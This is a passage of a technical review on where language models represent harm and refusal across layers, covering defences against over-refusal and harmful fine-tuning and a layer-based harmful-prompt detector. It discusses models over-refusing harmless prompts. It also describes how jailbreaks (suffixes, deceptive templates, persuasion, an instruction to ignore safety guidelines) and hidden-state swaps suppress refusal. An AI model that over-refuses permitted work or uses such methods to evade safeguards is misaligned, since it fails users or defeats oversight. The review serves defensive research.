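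Models may also represent harm and refusal at different depths. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts peaked at layer 9. The change that accompanies refusal kept growing up to layer 18, the last layer reported, and stayed almost at right angles to the harm direction. Some of that growth could be explained by hidden states generally getting larger in norm with depth.

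### What the final position can show

Li and colleagues read only the final position of the prompt, where Zhao's results suggest that refusal dominates. The gap they found may therefore show mainly where a model prepares to refuse, and the model may have recognised the harm at other positions or in earlier layers. Their flat harmful–harmful curve fits this interpretation, because refusals are similar across different kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for each kind of harm and found that the refusal directions were much more alike than the harmfulness directions. In Qwen2, the refusal direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the refusal directions for other categories, compared with 0.6 for the harmfulness direction.

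*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) supports this with evidence from 15 models. At the template token, a score based on the class means of harmful and harmless prompts was close to an ordinary refusal direction and added nothing measurable to it. The means mainly reflected the difference between refused and answered prompts, whichever prompts were used to compute them.

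Hidden states also seem to have less room for content near the end of the template. Reblitz-Richardson estimated the effective number of dimensions along which they vary at the token where the prompt ends and the answer begins. The estimate was between 8 and 15 in four models, while at positions inside the request it was more than 33 in the three models with published figures.

In models that reason before they answer, the clearest separation may appear only after the prompt. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* plotted last-layer hidden states for 300 harmful and 300 ordinary prompts. The two groups overlapped more at the last token before the reasoning and separated clearly at the last token before the answer.

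The final position still carries information about harm, however. Kwon's probe, which read that position, gave harmless prompts with alarming words an average harm score of only 0.225, even though Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of them. A probe that only detected refusal should have scored them much higher. This is compatible with Zhao's results because, as in the small-offset example, refusal can account for most of the distance between hidden states while harm remains readable along a direction that hardly affects the angles.

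A drawback of reading the last token of the request instead is that this token varies between prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how far prompts lay along a harm direction at this position. In 71 of 75 training runs, which token ended the request explained the result. If ordinary prompts usually end in a full stop and harmful ones don't, a supposed harm direction may largely detect punctuation. Subtracting the average for each final token removes this effect, and so does ending every request with the same token. The second option is simpler and restores the shared starting vector.

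### What jailbreaks change

Zhou and colleagues argue that jailbreaks stop a model's recognition of harm from leading to refusal, rather than preventing the recognition itself. Their early-layer classifiers still distinguished jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones, but the logit lens showed positive or mixed tokens in the middle layers instead of clearly negative ones. In Vicuna-7B, tokens such as "Sure" and "Step" dominated. In the more resistant Llama models, the disturbance was weaker and refusal recovered in later layers.

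The classifiers are weak evidence that the model still recognised harm, because they may have detected the odd suffixes and elaborate stories in jailbreak prompts instead. Zhou and colleagues also tried to imitate the effect of a jailbreak by replacing a harmful prompt's last-token hidden state at layer 23 with an average from five harmless prompts, only while the model generated its first token. The share of harmful requests answered rose from 11% to 79% in Vicuna-7B and from 0.2% to 24% in Llama-3-8B, but only from 0% to 2% in Llama-2-7B. The hidden state at this point therefore affects refusal in some models, but jailbreaks may not act there, since inserting a harmless prompt's state could remove a refusal however real jailbreaks work.

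Zhao and colleagues measured harm and refusal separately, using the score s averaged over all layers. Successful jailbreaks generally had low refusal scores at the end of the template. At the end of the request, the share with a positive harmfulness score depended on the method:

| Successful jailbreak | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 100% | 91% | 100% |
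| Deceptive template | 100% | 100% | 54% |
| Persuasion | 42% | 65% | 75% |

Suffixes seem to suppress refusal while leaving the harm signal in place. Persuasion more often weakens the harm signal too, perhaps because it rewrites the request to seem more innocent. As with Zhou's classifiers, strange text alone might push a prompt towards the harmful group. Testing harmless requests with the same suffixes and templates would show how large this effect is. Suppressed refusal affects the angular gap, since a successful jailbreak can lie close to ordinary prompts at the final position simply because the model is about to answer both.

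Hoffend (2025) informally tested how jailbreaks develop across layers in the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using 300 sets of three prompts: a base request, a variant meant to be harmful, and a paraphrase of the base as a baseline for changes in wording. At each layer, Hoffend subtracted the cosine distance between the base and its paraphrase from the distance between the base and the variant. For plain harmful prompts, the difference grew until layers 75 to 77 and then fell by 6–13% before the output. For jailbreak prompts, it peaked at layer 66 and fell by 51%.

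Hoffend suggests that the model might detect the jailbreak and then override the signal, but also lists simpler explanations. The most obvious is formatting, since the test had no harmless requests with fake system instructions or role-play. Another problem is that, in a published example, the distance is measured between two versions of one request, not between a harmless request and a harmful one. The base request asks how to break into a car, and the jailbreak variant puts an instruction to ignore safety guidelines before the same question. If the model is about to give both versions the same answer, their hidden states should converge in the last layers, whether or not that answer is a refusal. The fall in distance is therefore compatible with an override but is weak evidence for one.

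### Comparisons that would tell the readings apart

Plain ordinary and plain harmful prompts cannot distinguish wording, harm and refusal, because all three change together. Prompts that break the usual pattern can. For each such group, researchers can compute the mean angle to ordinary prompts minus the mean angle to refused harmful prompts at every layer. A positive value means that the group lies closer to the harmful prompts. The expected results are:

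| Test group | If wording matters | If harm matters | If refusal matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, mild words, refused | Ordinary | Harmful | Harmful |
| Harmless, alarming words, refused | Harmful | Ordinary | Harmful |
| Harmless, alarming words, answered | Harmful | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Harmful, alarming words, answered | Harmful | Harmful | Ordinary |

Comparing refused harmless prompts with answered harmful ones separates harm from refusal, as in Zhao's experiment. It is less effective at ruling out wording, because the refused harmless prompts usually contain the same alarming words as harmful ones. Adding the third group, harmless prompts that contain these words but get answered, helps with this. If "How do I kill a Python process?" is refused and "How do I kill time?" is answered, a difference between many such prompts can't come from the word "kill". In Kwon's test, the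 model refused 59% of 120 prompts, which leaves about 71 refused and 49 answered, enough for a first comparison.

Harmful prompts that the model answers are harder to collect, because well-trained models refuse nearly all the standard ones. If the answered prompts come from another dataset, the two groups again differ in source. With a model that refuses less reliably, such as SmolLM2, both refused and answered prompts can come from the same dataset. The answered prompts may still be milder, so human ratings of each request's harmfulness would help to match the groups.

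Another approach is to keep the requests fixed and change only the model's decision. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful examples until they answered new harmful requests, and the harmfulness score at the end of the request hardly changed. Measuring the angular gap at the final position in the same models would show how much of the gap depends on refusal. If it disappeared along with the refusals, that would point to the decision. If it remained, it would have to come from wording, harm or a trace of the earlier training that no longer controls the answer.

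## Finding the layers by other measures and by intervention

Li and colleagues chose their band of layers by scaling layers and counting refusals. Other researchers have chosen layers by how fast the gap between ordinary and harmful prompts grows, by how much fine-tuning disturbs each layer, or by what happens when they remove a layer. The chosen layers often differ, even for the same model, yet most of the defences built on them work. This is most likely because training can strengthen or weaken refusal from many different layers. If so, a defence's success is weak evidence that the layers it uses are special.

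### Where the gap grows fastest

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, wanted to reduce over-refusal by retraining only part of a model. They compute the three pair curves and combine them at each layer ℓ into a separation gap:

g(ℓ) = [C_OO(ℓ) + C_HH(ℓ)] / 2 − C_OH(ℓ)

The growth in separation at layer ℓ is g(ℓ) − g(ℓ − 1). The method takes a window of fixed size, about a third of the model's layers, and places it where the average growth is largest. The aim is to find the layers where the separation emerges, which may come well before the layers where it is widest.

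Unlike the angular gap, g uses all three pair curves. It equals half the squared distance between the class means of the length-one vectors, so it reflects any difference that appears only in the harmful–harmful curve. However, g can also be positive when the classes differ only in variety.

The average growth has a simpler form than the definition suggests. When the changes from layer to layer are added up, everything cancels except the two ends. For a window of w layers that starts at layer s, this leaves

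average growth = [g(s + w − 1) − g(s)] / (w − 1)

The choice therefore depends only on the gaps at the first and last layers of each window. A steady rise and a sudden jump in the middle count the same, and noise at a single layer can change which window is chosen.

In an invented example, a model has nine layers, numbered 0 to 8, and the window size is three. The two within-class curves are equal, and the third curve matches them in layers 0 and 1.

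| Layer | Within-class cosine | Ordinary–harmful cosine | g | Gap in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 18.8 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 23.5 |
| 7 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 25.1 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 25.8 |

The window from layer 4 to layer 6 has an average growth of (0.28 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.09. The window from 3 to 5 has 0.08, and all the others have less, so the rule selects layers 4 to 6. In degrees, the order reverses, with the gap growing by 6.0 degrees per layer from 3 to 5 and by 5.8 from 4 to 6. Cosine changes little over the first few degrees of separation, so a rule based on it tends to select slightly deeper layers than one based on angles.

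The rule gave layers 12–22 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 13–26 for Llama-2-13B-Chat and 15–23 for Gemma-7B-it. The paper counts layers from 0 in its formula and from 1 in its comparison of layer ranges, so each range could be off by one. Either way, the Llama-2-7B-Chat range shares only three or four layers with the 6–14 band that Li and colleagues found in the same model. The fixed width contributes to the difference. A window that always covers a third of the network cannot be as narrow as the five-layer band found in Phi-3.

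Chen and colleagues excluded over-refused prompts from the selection because the model already misjudges them. They plotted the last-token hidden states of these prompts separately, in two dimensions. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful and over-refused prompts were separate at layer 13 but overlapped increasingly in deeper layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that this overlap makes it harder for the model to distinguish them. The overlap could equally result from the decision to refuse, since a model that is about to refuse both kinds of prompt should represent them similarly at the final position. A two-dimensional plot can also hide a small offset that a linear probe would find.

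### Retraining the chosen layers

The researchers trained small add-on matrices in the chosen layers on 500 examples: 200 harmful prompts with refusals, and 200 ordinary prompts and 100 harmless but alarming prompts with helpful answers. They changed the usual training in two ways. First, they found the ten main directions among the weight updates computed from the harmful examples, and removed any component along these directions from the updates for the alarming prompts. This was meant to keep learning to answer the alarming prompts separate from learning to refuse. Second, they added a term to the loss that pushes the hidden states of harmful and over-refused prompts apart at the final layer.

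They tested the choice of layers by repeating the training on other parts of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives the share of harmless but alarming prompts that the model answered, as a simple average over five test sets.

| Layers trained | Prompts answered |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| 1–11 | 81.3% |
| 12–22 (chosen) | 90.9% |
| 23–32 | 76.6% |
| 1–32 | 90.9% |
| 14–24 | 80.9% |
| 13 only | 73.6% |

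Training the chosen third of the layers worked as well as training the whole model, and clearly better than training the first or last third. It reduced safety only slightly, with the share of safe replies to a collection of harmful requests falling from 99.8% to 98.6%, compared with 99.4% after training the whole model.

The result for layers 14–24 is harder to explain. This block shares nine of its eleven layers with the chosen one, yet it scored ten points lower. Layers 12 and 13 would have to be extraordinarily important to account for the gap, but training layer 13 alone achieved less than training any of the larger blocks. Plain fine-tuning of layers 12–22 on the same 500 examples, without either addition, reached 85.5%, which was higher than the full method's score on layers 14–24. The comparison gives one score per block, and some of the ten points may come from chance or from training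 settings that happen to suit the chosen block. Until someone repeats the runs with several random seeds, the table is good evidence for training the middle of the network, but it does not reliably show where the block should start and end.

### Curves that did not pick the layers

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* also plots similarity curves and trains middle layers, but it takes its choice of "mid layers" from an earlier defence, not from the curves. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the paper reports a gap that opens in several middle layers but doesn't give the layer numbers, so the curves are at most consistent with that choice.

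A different set of curves had more influence on the method. These curves show the cosine similarity of harmful prompts to each other, to ordinary prompts and to over-refused prompts. In all three models, the over-refused prompts were more similar to the harmful ones than the ordinary prompts were. The researchers concluded that training a model to reject harmful prompts will also push it to reject harmless prompts that it represents similarly.

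Their defence starts from a known technique that changes the hidden states of harmful exchanges until they are at right angles to the original ones. They weight each harmful example by how little it resembles an over-refused prompt. If h is the example's representation and m is the average over the over-refused prompts, then

weight ∝ exp( −cos(h, m) / T )

and the weights in a batch sum to one. The constant T controls how unequal the weights are. With T = 1 and a batch of two examples whose cosines with m are 0.9 and 0.5, the weights are 40% and 60%. With T = 4, which worked best for Mistral, they are 47.5% and 52.5%, so even a large difference in cosine hardly changes the training. The second part of the defence lengthens the training examples that preserve refusals, by placing the start of a harmful answer before the refusal. This should make the model less likely to refuse at the first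 word.

| Model | Over-refusal before | After | Successful jailbreaks before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40.3% | 25.4% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.5% | 21.0% | 46.1% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 14.8% | 18.1% | 17.1% |

Llama-3 improved on both measures. Mistral became much safer but refused more harmless prompts, although most competing defences increased its over-refusal even more. Qwen barely changed. These results show that the defence can work in the middle of a network, but the paper doesn't compare them with training other layers, so we don't know whether it would work equally well elsewhere.

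### Where fine-tuning disturbs harmful prompts most

A third criterion compares a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* studies models that became less safe after training on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B went from fulfilling 10.0% of harmful requests to 20.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B went from 13.3% to 25.3%. But similar training did not make Qwen2.5-14B less safe or increase harmful answers in Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B.

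To find the layers involved, the researchers used linear centred kernel alignment, or linear CKA, which measures how far two models arrange the same prompts in the same way. At one layer, they put the hidden states of n prompts from the original model into a matrix X, with one row per prompt, and those from the fine-tuned model into a matrix Y. After subtracting the average row from each matrix, they computed

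CKA = |YᵀX|² / ( |XᵀX| |YᵀY| )

where |·| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent calculation is easier to picture. For each model, write the dot products between all pairs of prompts into an n × n table. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, each treated as one long vector. A value of 1 means that the prompts have kept the same arrangement. If fine-tuning rotates every hidden state in the same way, or doubles them all in length, the CKA stays at 1.

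They calculated CKA separately for 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then took the ratio of the two losses in similarity:

r = (1 − CKA for harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA for harmless prompts)

At layer 20 of Qwen2.5-3B, the CKA was 0.920 for harmful prompts and 0.957 for harmless ones. These values fall short of 1 by 0.080 and 0.043, a ratio of about 1.9, so fine-tuning disturbed the arrangement of the harmful prompts almost twice as much. The ratio peaked in layers 20–26 of the 3B model, which has 36 layers, with a maximum of 2.27 at layer 23. In the 28-layer 7B model, it peaked in layers 15–19, where it was between 1.25 and 1.50.

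A ratio of two small numbers can easily be misleading. At layer 2 of the 3B model, the CKA was 0.989 for harmful prompts and 0.995 for harmless ones. The representations had hardly changed for either set, yet the ratio of the two changes was 2.17, close to the maximum. The researchers sensibly ignored such layers, but the criterion needs to require a minimum amount of change as well as a high ratio.

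If the harmful prompts are more alike than the harmless ones, their hidden states are less spread out after centring, so a random disturbance of the same size will lower their CKA more. The two sets also came from different public sources. Computing the ratio for two harmless sets from different sources would show how much of the peak comes from such differences.

The researchers also trained two linear probes at each layer. One predicted whether a prompt was harmful, and it remained about 98% accurate after fine-tuning. The other predicted whether the model would refuse, and after fine-tuning it did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The researchers concluded that the model still detects harmful prompts but no longer uses that information to refuse them.

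Another possible explanation for the second probe's failure is that the decision whether to comply moved into the reasoning, where a probe on the prompt's hidden states can't detect it. The training examples all contain long reasoning before the answer, and the fine-tuned models' harmful answers were concentrated in replies with such reasoning. The models still gave harmless replies to at least three-quarters of the harmful requests, so the probe's failure doesn't mean that refusal had disappeared.

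### Holding those layers in place

The defence in the same paper adds a penalty during fine-tuning. At each layer, the researchers first computed a safety direction S from 520 harmful requests, each paired once with a scripted refusal and once with the start of a compliant answer. The displacement of a hidden state along this direction is

d = (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning) · S

and the penalty is the average of d² over the chosen layers, multiplied by a constant. The model can move its hidden states freely in every other direction.

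In the 7B model, penalising layers 15–19 was enough to restore safety. The model fulfilled 11.3% of harmful requests, slightly below the original model's 13.3%. In the 3B model, penalising layers 20–26 almost eliminated the displacement there, but later layers were displaced as much as without the penalty, and safety did not recover. When the researchers extended the penalty to layers 19–32, the share of harmful requests fulfilled fell to 10.0%, the same as before fine-tuning. Scores on a test of graduate-level science questions ended 3.8 points below the original for the 3B model and 2.0 points below for the 7B model.

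The failed first attempt is the most useful result here. The CKA ratio correctly identified layers that fine-tuning had disturbed, but when those layers were protected, training could still produce the same harmful behaviour through other layers. Measuring a finished model could not have revealed this, because the later layers became a problem only once the earlier ones were protected.

The extended range also does not exactly follow the paper's stated rule, which is to include all neighbouring layers with a ratio above 1. That rule would add layer 18, which had a ratio of 1.31, and layers 33 to 35, which had ratios between 1.02 and 1.05.

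### Scaling layers one at a time

Zhang and colleagues use their signed score to select individual layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 13 had the highest score, +200, and layer 12 had the lowest, −185. A score of +200 means the model refuses 20 more harmless prompts when the layer's weights are 10% larger than when they are 10% smaller, or 40 more when the change is 20%. A method that selects contiguous bands would almost certainly include both layers or neither, although they have opposite effects.

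The researchers use the two extreme layers to repair a model after harmful fine-tuning. They train add-on matrices in only these layers, using 100 harmful prompts paired with safe replies. The matrices are active only for prompts whose hidden states resemble those of known harmful prompts, so that ordinary work is unaffected. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe replies to 11.4% of harmful test prompts. The repair reduced this to zero without lowering accuracy on the fine-tuning task.

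For two other models, they also repaired different layers. The table shows the share of unsafe replies.

| Layers repaired | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 49.4% |
| Lowest score only | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Highest score only | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| All layers except these two | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Repairing one layer was enough in each model, although Zhang and colleagues call it essential to repair both. In Mistral, repairing everything except the two selected layers reduced unsafe replies from 49.4% to 0.2%, almost as far as repairing the two together. Evidently, repairs to many different layers can restore refusal. This isn't quite a fair test of unimportant layers, because the remaining layers include some with fairly high scores and have many more weights to train. Repairing two layers with scores near zero would be a better test. If that worked as well,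 the score would be of little use for choosing which layers to repair.

The repair also did little against disguised requests. When the researchers translated harmful requests into Zulu, unsafe replies fell only from 66.8% to 61.5%.

### Four criteria on one model

The same paper compares the signed score with the measures behind three other defences, all on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Panacea adds a perturbation to the weights after fine-tuning, and its measure is the perturbation's size at each layer. Targeted Vaccine's measure is the size of the gradient that harmful data produce at each layer's hidden states, which shows how strongly the loss responds to changes there. Surgery's measure is the total divergence of the attention sinks in each layer, where attention sinks are tokens that attract a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning.

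| Measure | Top five layers, in order |
|---|---|
| Signed score (by size) | 13, 12, 10, 8, 15 |
| Panacea | 11, 9, 8, 12, 17 |
| Targeted Vaccine | 0, 18, 19, 1, 16 |
| Surgery | 0, 2, 1, 3, 4 |

The signed score shares two of its top five layers with Panacea and none with Targeted Vaccine or Surgery. Among the top ten, it shares four layers with Panacea, four with Targeted Vaccine and two with Surgery. This is roughly what chance would produce, since two random sets of ten layers out of 32 would share about three on average. Sharing at least two of the top five would also happen by chance about one time in six. The signed score and Panacea both favour layers 8 to 17, so they agree on the region if not on the individual layers. All four measures used the same model, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement.

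### Removing layers and confining hidden states

In an earlier study, *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (2024), Wei Zhao and colleagues removed layers from chat models and checked whether the models still refused harmful requests. The layers that mattered most for refusal were mainly early ones. The researchers then edited these and a few others to favour safe replies, which made the models more resistant to jailbreaks.

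Removal is biased towards early layers. Later layers depend on the output of early ones, so deleting an early layer can disrupt refusal by giving the rest of the network unfamiliar input, even if the deleted layer processed nothing related to harm. Removal can also miss layers that matter, because if either of two layers is enough to trigger a refusal, deleting only one does not prevent it.

Lang Gao and colleagues chose layers by testing how well a defence worked in them. Their 2025 paper, *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, reports that jailbreaks move a prompt's activations out of the region in which the model reacts reliably to harm, and that this shift matters most in the low and middle layers. Their defence pushes activations back when they cross the region's measured boundary. An automatic search tries the defence on different layers and keeps the selection that performs best. On average,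 the defence stopped more than 98% of attacks and reduced general ability by less than 2%. This is the most direct way for a defender to choose layers, but it can fit the choice to the attacks used in the search, so a fair test needs different attacks.

*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* uses causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a given part of a model, and traces harmful answers mainly to late layers. Early layers could still determine whether an answer is harmful. A late hidden state contains what the earlier layers contributed, so replacing it can change the answer even if an early layer determined it.

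### The choices side by side

The next table lists the chosen layers with their relative depth, from 0% at the model's input to 100% at its output. The percentages are approximate because some papers count layers from 0 and others from 1.

| Model | Criterion | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Refusals after scaling a band (Li and colleagues) | 6–14 of 32 | 19–47% |
| Llama-2-7B | Growth of the gap (Chen and colleagues) | 12–22 of 32 | 34–69% |
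| Llama-2-13B | Growth of the gap | 13–26 of 40 | 30–65% |
| Gemma-7B | Growth of the gap | 15–23 of 28 | 50–82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Signed score (Zhang and colleagues) | 12 and 13 of 32 | 38–44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Panacea's perturbation | 8, 9, 11, 12, 17 of 32 | 25–56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Targeted Vaccine's gradients | 0, 1, 16, 18, 19 of 32 | 0–6% and 50–63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Surgery's attention sinks | 0–4 of 32 | 0–16% |
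| Llama-3.1-8B | Large, steady separation (Huang and colleagues) | 22–30 of 32 | 69–97% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | CKA ratio (*Safety-Direction Penalty*) | 20–26 of 36, then 19–32 | 56–75%, then 53–92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CKA ratio | 15–19 of 28 | 54–71% |

The selected layer varies moderately between models under the same criterion, but it can vary much more between criteria on the same model. The growth rule selects about the same relative depth in both Llama-2 models and goes 15 to 20 percentage points deeper in Gemma-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B, different criteria select layers from the first to nearly the last.

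### Why the choices differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the criteria measure different stages of the same process. A model has to pick up signs of harm from the prompt, turn them into a tendency to refuse, and then produce the words of a refusal or an answer. Scaling measures how much a layer affects the tendency to refuse. The growth of the gap shows where the two classes move apart at the final position, which probably reflects refusal more than recognition. A large and steady gap appears only after most of that movement is over, so the rule that requires one selects later layers. Causal mediation measures effects on the answer and also points to late layers.

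Unlike the other measures, the CKA ratio depends on a particular fine-tuning run. Training the same model on other data could disturb different layers, even though the original model still recognises or refuses harm in the same layers. The high ratios in layers 20–26 of Qwen2.5-3B therefore reflect damage from fine-tuning on reasoning data, and they may not appear when a customer trains on medical notes.

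The studies also used different prompts. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal* used jailbreak prompts to represent malicious requests in its curves, while the CKA study used plain harmful prompts. The scaling tests used harmless questions containing alarming words, so they are the most likely to select layers that react to vocabulary.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. The growth rule depends on the gap at two layers, and a signed score of 200 may represent only 20 replies. The table has no error bands for any of the selections. For the measures based on hidden states, it would take little effort to resample the prompts and repeat each selection, and this would show which differences are too large to be noise.

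### Choosing a criterion

The growth of the gap is a reasonable starting point for a defender who wants to reduce over-refusal by retraining. Measuring it takes only a few hundred short runs and no generated text. But Chen and colleagues got the same average result by training every layer, and their training set has only 500 examples. A defender with enough memory and money to train the whole model may not need to choose layers. Otherwise, the neighbouring windows are worth training too, given how much the score changed when the block moved by two layers.

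The CKA ratio is suited to cases where a particular kind of fine-tuning has already damaged a model and the developer wants to repeat that fine-tuning safely. The developer must train the damaged model first, because the ratio compares that model with the original. After adding a penalty, the developer should also measure displacement in the unpenalised layers, because changes in those layers made the 3B model unsafe.

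Scaling one layer at a time is more informative than scaling bands for adjusting how readily a model refuses, because it reveals neighbouring layers with opposite effects. It is also quick, taking Zhang and colleagues 22 minutes for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The test should count refusals on harmful prompts as well as harmless ones, or it may select layers that make the model refuse everything more often.

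Explaining where a decision takes place requires activation patching, which Lee and colleagues apply to refusal, and none of the geometric measures can replace it.

The most informative control for any selection criterion is to apply the same defence to several randomly chosen sets of equally many layers. If the selected layers don't clearly outperform the random ones, any benefit comes from the defence rather than the method of finding the layers. None of the comparisons above includes this control. The closest are the shifted block in Llama-2-7B, which favours careful selection, and the repair of all the other layers in Mistral, which suggests that selection hardly matters.

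## Detecting harmful prompts from their path through the layers

A detector scores each prompt before the model writes anything, and the operator refuses or inspects prompts that score above a threshold. Defences that retrain or edit a model have to choose which layers to change, but a detector leaves the model unchanged, so it can read every layer. The simplest detector is a linear probe on one layer. Several recent designs combine many layers, and one of them, HERALD, is based on the idea that harmful prompts follow a characteristic path from the first layer to the last. Reading more layers helps somewhat, but there is little evidence that the shape of the path explains the improvement.

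### One direction per layer

The recipe for HERALD in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* has five steps.

1. Run labelled prompts through the model and store the last-token hidden state of every layer. The prompts come from WildGuardMix, a public dataset.
2. At each layer, find the direction that best separates harmful from harmless prompts.
3. For each prompt, compute the cosine between its hidden state and that layer's direction. A model with 32 layers gives a sequence of 32 numbers.
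4. Reduce the sequence to seven features.
5. Train a small neural network, with 288 parameters, to classify prompts by these features.

Step 2 uses linear discriminant analysis, which starts from the difference between the class means and gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot within each class. Let m_H and m_O be the mean hidden states of the harmful and harmless prompts at one layer. Let S be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together among prompts of the same class. The direction is

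v = S⁻¹ (m_H − m_O)

scaled to length one. Suppose that hidden states have only two entries, that the class means differ by 1 in each, and that the entries vary independently within each class, with variances of 4 and 0.25. Along the plain difference of means, (1, 1), the classes are 0.97 standard deviations apart. Discriminant analysis divides each difference by its variance, which gives (0.25, 4), and along this direction they are 2.06 standard deviations apart. In practice the gain is smaller. Replacing the difference of means with discriminant analysis raised HERALD's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points out of 100.

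With thousands of dimensions and a limited number of prompts, any estimate of S is noisy, and inverting it magnifies the noise. HERALD therefore mixes S with a multiple of the identity matrix, which is known as shrinkage. Without shrinkage, the score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.3 to 61.3.

The paper also reports that the directions are very stable. Directions computed on five random selections of 80% of the training prompts had an average cosine similarity above 0.97 at every layer reported. But any two of these selections share about 80% of their prompts, so their directions would be similar in any case. Comparing directions computed from two separate datasets would be a harder test.

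### Seven features of a sequence

Suppose a six-layer model gives the sequence 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.42, 0.50, and the threshold for onset is 0.2. The features are:

| Feature | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Final value | last number | 0.50 |
| Mean | 1.42 / 6 | 0.237 |
| Rise | 0.50 − 0 | 0.50 |
| Mean absolute curvature | (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.04) / 4 | 0.0425 |
| Monotonicity | 5 of 5 steps go up | 1 |
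| Onset layer | first number above 0.2 | 4 |
| Value at onset | number at layer 4 | 0.30 |

Curvature measures how much the step size changes. The steps here are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08, so the changes are 0.05, 0.05, −0.03 and −0.04. In the real detector, the onset threshold is the 90th percentile of the training sequences. If a prompt never crosses this threshold, its onset is undefined.

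Some features overlap. Most sequences start near zero, so the rise nearly equals the final value. Each layer also has its own direction, so the sequence is not quite a path in the ordinary sense. An increase from 0.30 to 0.42 may come from a change in the hidden state, the direction, or both.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores of harmless prompts rose in 49% of steps, about as often as in a random walk. Scores rose in 79% of steps for plain harmful requests, 83% for jailbreak prompts and only 58% for social stereotypes, which are therefore harder for HERALD to detect.

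The paper's explanation for its success with jailbreaks is less convincing. According to the paper, these prompts hide their intent at first and reveal it gradually, which produces a steady rise. Yet jailbreak prompts crossed the threshold at layer 7.4 on average, before plain harmful requests did at layer 14.2. Also, a prompt that reveals its purpose gradually from word to word need not produce a steady rise from layer to layer, because HERALD follows the last token, where attention can draw on the whole prompt from the first layer. The early rise may instead reflect the distinctive style of jailbreak prompts, such as role-play and long instructions.

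### HERALD against guard models

HERALD was tested on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and on eight sets of prompts. F1 for harmful prompts combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. Each score here is the average of that F1 and the equivalent F1 for harmless prompts, out of 100. HERALD's average over the eight sets was 89.3 on OLMo2-7B, 86.3 on both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and 84.7 on Qwen3-8B.

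The main competitors are guard models, which are separate language models trained to classify prompts from their text. The four compared are Aegis 2.0, MD-Judge, ShieldGemma-2 and Llama-Guard-3-8B. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, HERALD scored 98.4 with OLMo2, against 96.9 for ShieldGemma-2, the best guard. The published table contradicts the text's claim that HERALD beat every guard with all four models. With the three models other than OLMo2, HERALD scored between 92.1 and 95.8, behind both ShieldGemma-2 and Llama-Guard-3-8B.

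Even with OLMo2, HERALD scored 4.3 points below Llama-Guard-3 on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, and 8.4 points below it on OpenAI's moderation set. The paper gives Llama-Guard-3's average as 87.8, which seems to be wrong because the eight scores in the paper's table average 90.3, slightly higher than HERALD's best result. HERALD did better than Llama-Guard-3 on five of the eight sets and much worse on two.

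HERALD may also have benefited from familiar phrasing in the jailbreak test, as the paper acknowledges, because WildJailbreak and the training data share a source. On 412 prompts that shared little wording with the training set and used kinds of attack absent from it, HERALD scored 95.7 with OLMo2, against 94.8 for Llama-Guard-3.

HERALD's clearest advantage is that it needs less memory and computation than a guard model. Its directions take up 262 kilobytes for a model with 32 layers, while a guard model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes and must be run separately on every prompt.

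HERALD flagged 1.1% to 1.4% of harmless prompts on average across seven benchmarks. Several of the benchmarks contain code, mathematics or exam questions, which are easy to tell from harmful requests. HERALD flagged 2.9% to 6.1% of prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions that is probably the closest of the seven to what users ask.

### What the sequence adds to one layer

The paper reran HERALD with different inputs, which shows how much the sequence contributes. The table gives the average F1.

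| Input to the classifier | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 84.7 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| Scores from all layers, no features | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.4 |
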